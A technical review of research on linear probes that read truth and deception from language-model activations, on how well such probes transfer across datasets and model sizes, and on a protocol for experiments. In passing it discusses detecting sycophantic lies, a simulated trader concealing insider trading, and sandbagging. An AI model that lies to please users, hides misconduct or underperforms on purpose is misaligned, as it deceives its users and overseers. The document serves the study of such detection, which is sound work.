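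Neither study shows whether model size matters. Stacey and colleagues tested six models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, but no two sizes from the same family, and David and colleagues tested their probes only on Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies' results do suggest repeating Haller and colleagues' comparison first in the middle layers of the 70-billion-parameter model and at a token a little after the end of each statement, where separability that the original probes missed is most likely to be found.

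## Why would model size change how well a direction transfers?

Frozen probes often failed where retrained probes did well, because the direction they learned from the source data did not transfer. Whether a larger model reduces this problem depends on why the probe learned that direction.

Marks and Tegmark propose that larger models represent more general concepts. In their view, a small model's activations mainly reflect surface features of the text, such as which words it contains, while a large model's activations also reflect abstract properties that very different sentences share, possibly including truth. A mid-sized model might represent something narrower than truth, such as whether a sentence mentions two closely associated things, like Beijing and China.

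### Two competing features

Marks and Tegmark make this more precise with two features, f⁺ and f⁻. Both correlate with truth in the source dataset, but in the target dataset f⁺ correlates with truth and f⁻ with falsehood. If the source dataset contains statements about cities and the target dataset contains their negations, f⁺ could be truth and f⁻ could be close association between the places named. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" name the same closely associated pair, but only the first is true. Which feature the probe learns depends on their salience, meaning how much the activations vary along each.

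The earlier toy model of negation has the same structure, with g as the size of f⁺ and q as the size of f⁻. The axis from false to true statements is (g, q) in the source dataset and (g, −q) in the target dataset. The cosine of the angle between these axes is (g² − q²) / (g² + q²), which is also the share of separation that a frozen probe keeps.

The three invented models below have round clusters with a standard deviation of 1. In all three, a probe has an AUROC of 0.987 on its source dataset, and so does a probe retrained on the target.

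| More salient feature (invented models) | g | q | Angle between the axes | Frozen probe's AUROC on the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f⁻ | 0.50 | 1.50 | 143° | 0.04 |
| Neither | 1.12 | 1.12 | 90° | 0.50 |
| f⁺ | 1.50 | 0.50 | 37° | 0.96 |

A larger model could therefore transfer far better with the same in-distribution accuracy and separability, but only if f⁺ grew relative to f⁻. If a larger model doubled both features, the angle would stay the same, and the AUROC in the first row would fall from 0.04 to almost 0.

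The probe's training method also affects how much weight each feature gets. Suppose that in the middle model, activations within each class are twice as spread out along f⁻ as along f⁺. A difference-of-means probe doesn't account for the spread, so it stays at 0.50 on the target. Logistic regression, given enough data, puts less weight on the noisier feature and reaches 0.86. This is one possible reason difference-of-means probes did worse than the others in the smallest LLaMA-2 model but not in the larger ones.

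### "Larger than" and "smaller than"

In the clearest example, Marks and Tegmark took LLaMA-2's activations on statements that compare two numbers and plotted them along their principal components, the perpendicular directions in which they vary most. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the statements clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than". In the 70-billion-parameter model, true and false statements separated along a common direction for both comparisons.

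Here f⁻ could plausibly be whether the first number is bigger than the second, though Marks and Tegmark do not identify the feature. When the first number is bigger, "larger than" statements are true and "smaller than" statements are false. Activations that mainly represented the order of the numbers would therefore produce the opposite axes seen in the mid-sized model.

That model also seems to have a weaker general feature. As the accuracies by size showed, probes trained on both kinds of comparison transferred well to Spanish vocabulary in this model too. Training on both kinds cancels f⁻ and leaves whatever they share. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters may therefore change how salient the general feature is, rather than whether it exists.

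One result does not fit this account well. If adding the opposite statements only removed a misleading feature, the resulting direction should affect the model's answers about Spanish words at least as much as before. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this held for cities, where adding negated statements raised the effect of the difference-of-means direction on false statements from 0.77 to 0.85, on the earlier scale where 1 is a full reversal. But for numbers, adding "smaller than" statements cut the effect from 0.71 to 0.26, which Marks and Tegmark call surprising and do not explain. In the largest model, the same addition made almost no difference (0.67 and 0.66).

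If f⁺ becomes stronger relative to f⁻ as models grow, the angle between the two axes should narrow. The evidence consists of plots of one pair of datasets at three sizes of LLaMA-2, and Bao and colleagues' count of topics on which probes still worked on negated statements. Both analyses used one layer per model, so part of the change may again come from how early in the network the axes align, rather than whether they align.

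A model fitted by Bürger and colleagues offers a way to measure the change. They approximate the activation for a statement on topic i as

μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P,

where μᵢ is the topic's mean activation, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The axis for affirmative statements is t_G + t_P and the axis for negated ones is t_G − t_P. As in the toy model, the axes point in broadly the same direction only if t_G, the general direction, is longer. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models of 7 to 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the reversing direction does not disappear with size. Comparing the two lengths at every layer in several sizes of one family would test the prediction directly.

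### The case for separate directions

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* takes the opposing view, that each kind of task has its own truth direction. The researchers had models answer questions from seven datasets covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Another language model judged the answers, and probes predicted from the answering models' activations whether each answer was correct. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge datasets but mostly failed on biology and mathematics.

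The paper offers two main pieces of evidence besides the low cosines between the learned directions. First, sparse probes, trained with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, relied on almost entirely different coordinates of the activation vector for different tasks. Second, the best combination of six tasks' directions did worse on the seventh task than a probe trained on that task, so the six directions did not contain everything useful for it. A more complex classifier with 16 small neural networks did no better when trained on the other six tasks.

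Another of the paper's arguments is weaker. Adding up the weights of all seven probes worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets. The researchers take this as evidence that the directions are perpendicular, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But overlapping directions reinforce each other if they point the same way, and cancel only if they are opposed. If the clusters were round, perpendicular directions would cause a much larger loss than the slight one the researchers found. The sum of seven perpendicular directions of equal length would keep only 1/√7, or 38%, of the separation on each task, which would lower an AUROC of 0.95 to 0.73.

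If the separation between tasks is a basic feature of language models, the cosines should stay low as models grow, even if retrained probes improve. The paper cannot test this because its three models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Phi 4 Mini and Llama 3.1 8B) come from different families and have at most about 8 billion parameters.

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) compared two model sizes in each of two families, Llama and Qwen 2.5. For each of three question sets, they computed a direction as the average difference between a model's activations for correct and incorrect answers, then measured the cosines between the three directions. The directions became more similar with model size in Qwen but not in Llama. In Llama, the absolute cosines were below 0.16 at 1 billion parameters and at most 0.10 at 8 billion. In Qwen, they were also below 0.16 at 1.5 billion, but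 at 7 billion the cosine between ARC (science questions) and a biology exam was 0.31, and the cosine between ARC and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) had risen from −0.02 to 0.17.

These cosines are probably too low, because each direction comes from only about 50 questions. Armstrong and colleagues report the length of the ARC direction relative to the average spread of a coordinate, and in the larger Llama it was 11.2. Averaging 50 vectors of pure noise with 4,096 coordinates would give √(4096/50), or about 9.0. By this estimate, noise makes up about two thirds of the direction's squared length. If the other directions are equally noisy, correcting for noise raises the largest cosine from 0.10 to about 0.29. The same calculation for the larger Qwen raises it from 0.31 to 0.46. These corrections may be too large, because doubling the number of questions should shorten a noisy direction,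 but in two smaller models the relative length barely fell. After the correction, the families still differ, but the directions look less separate in both.

### Perpendicular probes can agree

Two probes whose directions have a cosine of zero can still give nearly the same scores. Suppose two coordinates of the activation vector have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. One probe reads only the first coordinate and another reads only the second. Their directions are perpendicular, but their scores have a correlation of 0.9.

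Ying and colleagues therefore compare probes using the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B)),

where w_A and w_B are the learned directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data. In the example, this gives 0.9. More generally, w_AᵀΣw_B is the covariance of the two probes' scores, so the formula gives the correlation between those scores on the test data. Directions along which the activations hardly vary have almost no influence on it. This matters because Ying and colleagues estimate that their activations vary along fewer than 100 effective dimensions, although each vector has 8,192 numbers.

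Across pairs of datasets in Llama-3.3-70B, this measure explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. The 98% is less remarkable than it seems because a probe trained on the target dataset is nearly perfect there. Its scores closely follow the labels, so another probe whose scores correlate strongly with them must also separate the classes. If the first probe's scores were exactly the labels, a correlation of 0.1 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.56, a correlation of 0.5 to 0.79 and a correlation of 0.8 to 0.97, assuming classes of equal size and bell-shaped scores. The result is good evidence that ordinary cosines understate how similar probes are, but it does not explain why some pairs of probes agree and others do not.

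Armstrong and colleagues' results show that a direction can transfer well despite a low cosine with the target dataset's own direction. In the smaller Qwen, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, but choosing biology answers with the ARC direction was 20.4 percentage points more accurate than choosing the model's most probable answer. The biology exam's own direction gave no improvement, probably because it was noisy due to the few examples available.

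*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* reports failed transfers as AUROCs on real data, so a different measure of similarity cannot account for them. A different measure does weaken the argument from low cosines and from sparse probes that share few coordinates. If larger models have more general directions, the Mahalanobis cosines between tasks should rise with model size. But these cosines closely track transfer AUROC, so comparing them across sizes would provide little independent evidence.

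### General and specific directions together

Ying and colleagues argue that both sides are partly right. Under their "truthfulness spectrum hypothesis", a model has some directions that separate true from false in every domain, some that do so in several domains, and some that do so in only one. A probe trained on a single domain may learn a mixture of these directions.

To find the general directions, the researchers trained a probe on all domains together, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this several times. The first direction's accuracy was between 0.85 and 1.00 in each domain. After removing the directions shared by all or several domains, they trained probes on one domain at a time. Most of these probes were accurate in their own domain and near chance in the others.

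Ying and colleagues' joint probes were trained on examples from every domain, so their success doesn't contradict the failures of probes trained on six tasks and tested on a seventh. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, probes trained on every task were also only slightly worse than specialised ones. Both results are consistent with a direction that works on all the tasks but is hard to find without examples from each.

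Finding such a direction doesn't show that the model has a single concept of truth, because joint training could assemble it from several narrower ones. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility after testing how the directions affect Llama-3.1-8B's answers to factual questions. Shifting the model's activations along the specific directions slightly increased its preference for correct answers on average, while shifting them along the general direction slightly reduced it.

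Probes trained on other domains have limited success at detecting sycophantic lies, which the model tells to please the user. In this dataset, the model first answers an exam question on its own, then answers it again after a user who claims to be an expert suggests an answer. Switching to the user's answer counts as a lie. The table gives the AUROC on these lies for probes trained on four ordinary types of truth.

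| Llama model | Before post-training | Chat version |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| 70B | 0.74 | 0.62 |

Post-training lowered AUROC by 12 to 15 points, while a ninefold increase in model size raised it by at most 3. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training separates sycophantic lies from other falsehoods in the model's activations. In Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the same effect appeared only when they penalized the probe's weights much more strongly, so the conclusion depends partly on how they trained the probe.

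The spectrum hypothesis does not predict whether transfer improves with size. A larger model could develop more general directions, more specific ones or both, and transfer would depend on which ones a probe learns from the source data. The Llama results come closest to testing this, and they show almost no effect of size. However, they cover only one difficult transfer at two sizes, and each model's dataset consists of its own answers, so the two models were not tested on exactly the same data.

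### Directions that the source data do not favour

A model may have a direction that transfers well even if ordinary training does not find it. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using roleplaying scenarios. They tested it on a simulated stock trader's reports, which may hide insider trading, and on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probe already had an AUROC of 0.874 on a third dataset, in which the trader confirms its story, so there was less room for improvement there.

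They then restricted the probe to a few of the top 100 principal components of the roleplaying activations. Starting with none, they repeatedly added the component that most improved AUROC on labelled target examples, then tested the resulting probe on other target examples. They used target labels only to choose components and always fitted the probe's weights to the roleplaying data. The selected sets averaged 15 components for the trader's reports and 14 for sandbagging.

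| Probe | AUROC, trader's reports | AUROC, sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on roleplaying, all coordinates | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on roleplaying, components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Retrained on the target dataset | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Choosing the same number of highest-variance components worked far less well on these two datasets. Choosing the components that the original probe weighted most heavily also worked far less well, only matching the probe that used all coordinates. The signals most useful for roleplaying were evidently not the ones that transferred.

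The two-feature account shows why this can happen. In the first invented model, where f⁻ is more salient, restricting the probe to f⁺ would raise its AUROC on the target from 0.04 to 0.76 but lower its AUROC on the source from 0.987 to 0.76. Training the probe to do well on the source data therefore doesn't favor this restriction.

This weakens an argument by Bao and colleagues, who attribute failures on negated statements to the language model because four kinds of probe gave similar results. All four were trained on the same affirmative statements, so they could all have relied on the same misleading feature, even if the model also had a more general one.

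The results with target labels are an upper bound, since someone facing a new kind of deception would not have those labels. The search also chose different components for each target, and only five were chosen for more than one, so it did not find a single general deception direction. The second row of the table is more relevant in practice. For that row, a language model read the roleplaying examples at the two extremes of each component and rated how well the contrast would generalise. Using the 19 components it rated highest closed 78% of the gap between the original probe and the upper bound on the trader's reports, but only 25% on sandbagging.

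If selection is the main obstacle, size could help or hurt. A larger model may make the general feature more salient, so an ordinary probe is more likely to learn it. But its activation vectors also have more dimensions, so with the same number of source examples, a probe has more ways to separate the classes using features that do not transfer. Limiting the probes to the same small number of well-chosen components at every size should reduce any difference that comes from selection.

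Yoo and Skapars tested only one model and one source dataset, so they did not measure the effect of model size. The nearest comparison is Cho and colleagues' work on two sizes of Qwen2. Probes limited to the five directions most closely tied to the source labels kept about the same share of separation at both sizes. But choosing components by their usefulness on the source dataset did not improve transfer in Yoo and Skapars' experiment, so the Qwen2 probes may have missed more general directions at either size.

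## How should an experiment compare models of different sizes?

A larger model usually has more layers and longer activation vectors than a smaller one, and its developers may have trained it on different data. Each of these differences can change a probe's transfer accuracy, so experimenters have to hold them constant or measure their effects before attributing a result to size.

### Choosing the layer

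An experiment that probes only early layers can miss a real effect of model size. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes to read facts about spelling, such as a word's last letter, in 16 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared activations at the end of a question about the word with activations at the end of a neutral sentence containing it. On all four tasks where the question mattered, its benefit grew with model size, but this growth disappeared in the first quarter of each network. The study held out words rather than whole datasets, so it did not measure transfer between datasets.

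Probing the same layer number in every model is the simplest rule, but it compares models at different relative depths when they have different numbers of layers. Layer 12 is 46% of the way through the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B but 29% of the way through the 42 layers of Gemma-2-9B. A difference of a few layers can change a probe's results substantially. In Llama-3.1-8B, Poulis and colleagues' city probes reversed the labels of negated statements up to layer 10, but not in the middle layers.

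Probing at the same relative depth is fairer, but it assumes that all models reach the same stage of processing at the same fraction of their depth. On one of Acharya and colleagues' tasks, the question made a word's most frequent letter easier for a probe to read than it was at the word itself. This happened at a median depth of 77% in the eight smaller models and 59% in the eight larger ones. The trend was not significant in three similar comparisons. If the trend is real, probing every model at 65% depth would tend to exaggerate the effect of size.

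Researchers can instead choose each model's layer by its score on validation examples, but the result then depends on where those examples come from. Mishra and colleagues picked the best layer separately for each writing style when they reported that textbook-trained probes lost about 0.10 AUROC on other styles. They also calculated the loss under two other rules for choosing the layer. The last column averages four models, including one not shown.

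| How the layer was chosen | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best layer for each style | 0.064 | 0.085 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| One layer, best across all four styles | 0.049 | 0.061 | 0.094 | 0.080 |
| One layer, best on textbook style | 0.177 | 0.162 | 0.148 | 0.160 |

Changing how the layer was chosen was enough to reverse the comparison between models of different sizes. The smallest model lost the least AUROC when target data helped to choose the layer, but the most when only source data were used. Neither order is good evidence about size, because the models come from different families and the test covers only 100 facts.

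Choosing the layer on target data also inflates transfer scores. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) found that, in models of brain recordings, choosing the layer on test data raised the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, this choice alone made an intermediate layer appear to beat the model's output. The bias can be much smaller when the validation and test examples come from the same dataset. Acharya and colleagues put it at 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task.

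Having more layers to choose from adds only a little to this bias. If all layers were equally good and had independent errors, the best score among 32 layers would exceed the average by 2.1 standard errors, and the best among 80 by 2.4. With a standard error of 0.03, the deeper model would gain about 0.01 over the shallower one. Neighbouring layers tend to make similar errors, which reduces this advantage further.

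Choosing a better layer can greatly improve accuracy under distribution shift. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, trained linear probes on the source data at different layers of image models. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, accuracy in the worst-performing subgroup was 56.0% at the last layer and 82.0% at the best intermediate layer. On four sets of unusual or restyled ImageNet pictures, the average gain was only 0.3 to 2 points. They used data from the shifted distribution to choose the layer, so someone without such data might gain much less. In-distribution accuracy was a poor guide to the best layer because it generally rose with depth, while accuracy under the shift did not.

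*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the leak by choosing the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC on the training data. This rule cannot favour any target dataset, but its choice becomes arbitrary when probes at many layers are nearly perfect. On the city statements, where probes are nearly perfect from layer 4, the rule could pick a layer where the probe reverses true and false on negated statements.

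A compromise is to choose the layer using a development dataset that is neither a source nor a target in the final comparison. For example, researchers could choose the layer where city probes transfer best to negated city statements, then measure transfer to Spanish vocabulary at that layer. Every model should have the same number of candidate layers, spread evenly through the network. Acharya and colleagues used 12. Haller and colleagues used six, which left more than 40 consecutive layers of their largest model untested. A plot of transfer accuracy at every candidate layer would show whether the conclusion depends on the choice of layer.

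### Longer activation vectors

Activation vectors have 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. A linear probe has one weight for each number, so the same training set constrains the larger model's probe less. Poulis and colleagues trained their city probes on 1,116 statements, about one for every two weights in Gemma-2-2B and one for every four in Llama-3.1-8B. With fewer examples than weights, a linear probe can usually fit any set of labels perfectly, even random ones.

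The effect is easy to calculate for a difference-of-means probe. Suppose the classes are round clusters in d dimensions, with centres Δ standard deviations apart, and the training set has n examples, half from each class. Random errors in the two means tilt the learned direction away from the true one. The cosine of the angle between them is about

1 / √(1 + 4d / (nΔ²)).

With Δ = 3 and 200 examples, the cosine is 0.42 for 2,048 dimensions and 0.23 for 8,192. In-distribution AUROC would be 0.82 and 0.69, respectively. It would rise to 0.97 and 0.95 with 5,000 examples, and to 0.98 in both cases with unlimited data.

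This is close to a worst case, because real activations vary mainly along far fewer directions. With 100 dimensions, the upper end of Ying and colleagues' estimate, the probe would reach 0.97 from 200 examples. A random tilt also shrinks the separation by the same factor on source and target, so the share of separation kept in transfer does not change. Logistic regression can degrade more in transfer, because it may use the extra coordinates to fit patterns found only in the source data.

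Regularisation, usually a penalty of λ‖w‖² added to the training loss, reduces this problem. But the same λ can restrict probes on two models by different amounts, because the models' activations differ in scale as well as in number of coordinates. Researchers can rescale each coordinate to a standard deviation of 1 and choose λ for each model by cross-validation on the source data.

Researchers should also check the result with another kind of probe. When Mishra and colleagues replaced logistic regression with difference of means at the same layers, the average loss across styles fell from 0.095 to 0.075 AUROC. In Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.126 to 0.073, but in Llama-3-8B it barely changed, from 0.104 to 0.101. Qwen therefore looked less robust than Llama with logistic regression but more robust with difference of means.

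An equal-dimension control reduces every model's activations to the same number of coordinates before the probes are trained. Researchers can project the activations onto random directions or onto the top principal components of the source data. In the final layers of Acharya and colleagues' models, probes on the top components were about 0.10 more accurate than probes on random subspaces of the same size. But Yoo and Skapars found that the components with the most variance are not always the ones that transfer, so the control should be repeated with different numbers of dimensions. If a difference between model sizes disappears every time, width is a likely explanation, although the projection may also have removed useful information.

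Some activations can have the same length in models of different sizes. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) probed the outputs of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Each output had 128 numbers in all three of their models. But they combined several heads in each probe, and larger models usually have more heads to choose from, so equal output lengths don't make the comparison fully even.

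### The variety of the training data

A probe trained on several datasets is less likely to depend on a quirk of one of them. Liu and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on TruthfulQA in LLaMA-2-7B-chat that was 82.3% accurate on held-out TruthfulQA questions but only 54.4% on eight other datasets. A probe trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task reached 69.2% on the same eight, whose three types of task were absent from its training data. The variety of datasets mattered far more than the number of examples, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800.

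Later results support this but also show its limits. Mishra and colleagues kept the total at 400 training facts but divided them among four writing styles. This raised AUROC on the three non-textbook styles by 0.061, recovering almost two thirds of the original loss. The improvement on clinical notes was about twice as large in Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3-8B, so the variety of the training data can affect models differently. But averaged over the four styles, a probe trained only on patient language did almost as well as the probe trained on all four (0.728 and 0.729).

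David and colleagues trained detectors of malicious requests on 28 datasets and tested them on a 29th, holding out each dataset in turn. The best type of probe had an average AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 in-distribution. The standard deviation of accuracy across held-out datasets was 0.25 to 0.30, compared with 0.01 in ordinary cross-validation. Some datasets had as few as 25 examples, which accounts for part of the spread. Even so, results still depended heavily on which dataset was held out, despite the varied training data.

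A study of model size should test both probes trained on one dataset and probes trained on all but one. If the larger model's probes transfer better only when trained on a single dataset, its general direction may be easier to find from narrow data. If they transfer better only when trained on many datasets, the larger model may have a general direction that probes can't find from any single dataset.

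The training and target datasets should not share facts. When Mishra and colleagues tested probes on rewritten versions of all 500 questions, including the training questions, AUROC fell by an average of 0.053 instead of 0.095. Probes on larger models usually have more weights and can memorise more examples, so overlap could favour those models.

### Separating size from family

Liu and colleagues tested their multi-dataset probes on three models from two families:

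| Model | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 72.6% | 73.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.2% | 77.1% |

They conclude that more advanced models have a clearer truth direction. But the two 7-billion-parameter models differ by 6.6 points with difference of means, almost twice the gap between the two sizes of LLaMA-2. The 6.6-point gap could itself have several causes, because Mistral-7B was a base model while both LLaMA-2 models had chat training.

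The fairest comparison uses several sizes from one release of one family, either all base models or all post-trained ones. Models that share a brand name can come from different releases, as Poulis and colleagues' two Llama models do (Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.1). Repeating the comparison in other families shows whether the result is general.

Testing base and post-trained versions at every size would separate the effect of post-training from the effect of size. Acharya and colleagues could not isolate the effect of post-training, because their six post-trained models were all Qwen3 or Phi-4 and their base models all came from other families. Any difference between the two groups could therefore have come from the model family. In the Llama models that Ying and colleagues tested, post-training changed transfer far more than size did, so failing to separate the two could easily reverse a conclusion.

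The experiment should also use the same prompt for every model. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question about whether a statement was correct made the learned directions for simple facts almost perpendicular to the original ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on two-step arithmetic transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but had an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. If researchers used the question only for chat models, they could mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of post-training.

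### Many cells, few models

Three model sizes provide only three points for estimating a trend. If size had no effect, the average scores of three models would still rise with size one time in six. The odds fall to one in 24 with four models and one in 120 with five. Adding datasets makes each average more precise but does not change these odds.

The cells of a transfer table are not independent either. Ten datasets give 90 transfers between different datasets, but each dataset is involved in 18 of them. Suppose the larger model's advantage in each cell is the sum of a source effect, a target effect and random error, all independent. With D datasets, the variance of its average advantage is

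(V_source + V_target) / D + V_error / (D(D − 1)).

If each of the three parts has a standard deviation of 3 points, the standard error of the average is 1.4 points. Treating the 90 cells as independent would give about 0.5 points, so an average advantage of 2 points would appear to be 3.7 standard errors from zero instead of 1.5.

Resampling by dataset accounts for this dependence. Researchers draw ten datasets from the original ten with replacement, so some repeat and others are left out. They keep all transfers between different datasets in the draw, counting repeats, and calculate the difference between the models' average scores. They use the same draw for every model so that a difficult dataset affects them all. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences gives an interval. With only four or five datasets, the interval will probably be too narrow.

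An experiment should also measure how much its results depend on the choice of test examples. Mishra and colleagues did this by resampling facts rather than statements, which kept the correct and incorrect answers to each question together. With 100 held-out facts, Llama-3-8B's in-distribution AUROC was 0.80, with an interval from 0.74 to 0.86.

A regression can combine several families:

score = β·log₁₀(parameters) + family + source + target + model + error.

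Here β is the change in score for a tenfold increase in parameters. The family term restricts β to comparisons within families, so a family with only one model adds nothing to the estimate. The source and target terms adjust for differences in dataset difficulty, which matters most when some cells are missing. The model term is a random effect shared by all of a model's cells, and it keeps the regression from treating 90 transfers in one model as if they came from 90 different models. β can also vary by source and target, since size may help on some datasets but not others.

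With one family of three sizes, the 95% interval for β extends 12.7 standard errors on each side of the estimate, as it would for any line fitted to three points. With four families of three sizes each, it extends only 2.4 standard errors. The score can be transfer accuracy or the target drop. Adding in-distribution accuracy to the regression tests whether larger models have greater effective robustness.

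Researchers should run the regression on a logit scale as well as on raw scores. In Acharya and colleagues' last-letter task, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the accuracy of the model's own answers fell from 0.42 in the smallest models to 0.01 in the largest. The gap's correlation with log model size was −0.81 on raw scores, but only −0.31 and not significant on a logit scale. The researchers had decided in advance to claim a trend only if it held on the logit scale, so they did not claim one.

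### A protocol

1. Choose several model families with at least three sizes each, and keep release and post-training constant within each family.
2. Choose at least ten datasets for the transfer table and a separate one for development. Remove facts that appear in more than one dataset, except where a shift deliberately rewrites the same facts, and then keep each fact on one side of the training–test split.
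3. Fix the prompt, the training examples and the main measure of loss before looking at any transfer results.
4. Extract activations at the same number of evenly spaced layers in every model, and choose each model's layer on the development dataset.
5. Train regularised logistic regression and difference-of-means probes on each source, and test them unchanged on every target.
6. Retrain the probes on each target with the same number of examples and at the same layer.
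7. Repeat the main comparison with equal dimensions, with probes trained on all datasets but one, and with shuffled labels, which should give chance accuracy.
8. Calculate the loss against both the source and the retrained probe, then estimate the effect of size by regression and by resampling datasets.

The main published table should have a row for every combination of model, source and target. The invented example below uses 1,000 test statements per dataset, half of them true, and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

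| Model (invented) | Source → target | In-distribution accuracy | Transfer accuracy | Retrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Cities → Spanish | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) | 0.62 (0.59–0.65) | 0.64 (0.61–0.67) |
| Large | Cities → Spanish | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) |
| Small | Spanish → cities | 0.64 (0.61–0.67) | 0.63 (0.60–0.66) | 0.70 (0.67–0.73) |
| Large | Spanish → cities | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.90 (0.88–0.92) | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) |

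These intervals account only for variation in the choice of test statements, so the average effect of size needs a separate interval, calculated by resampling datasets. If researchers also release each probe's score for every statement, others can calculate AUROC, try new cutoffs and compare models on the same statements.
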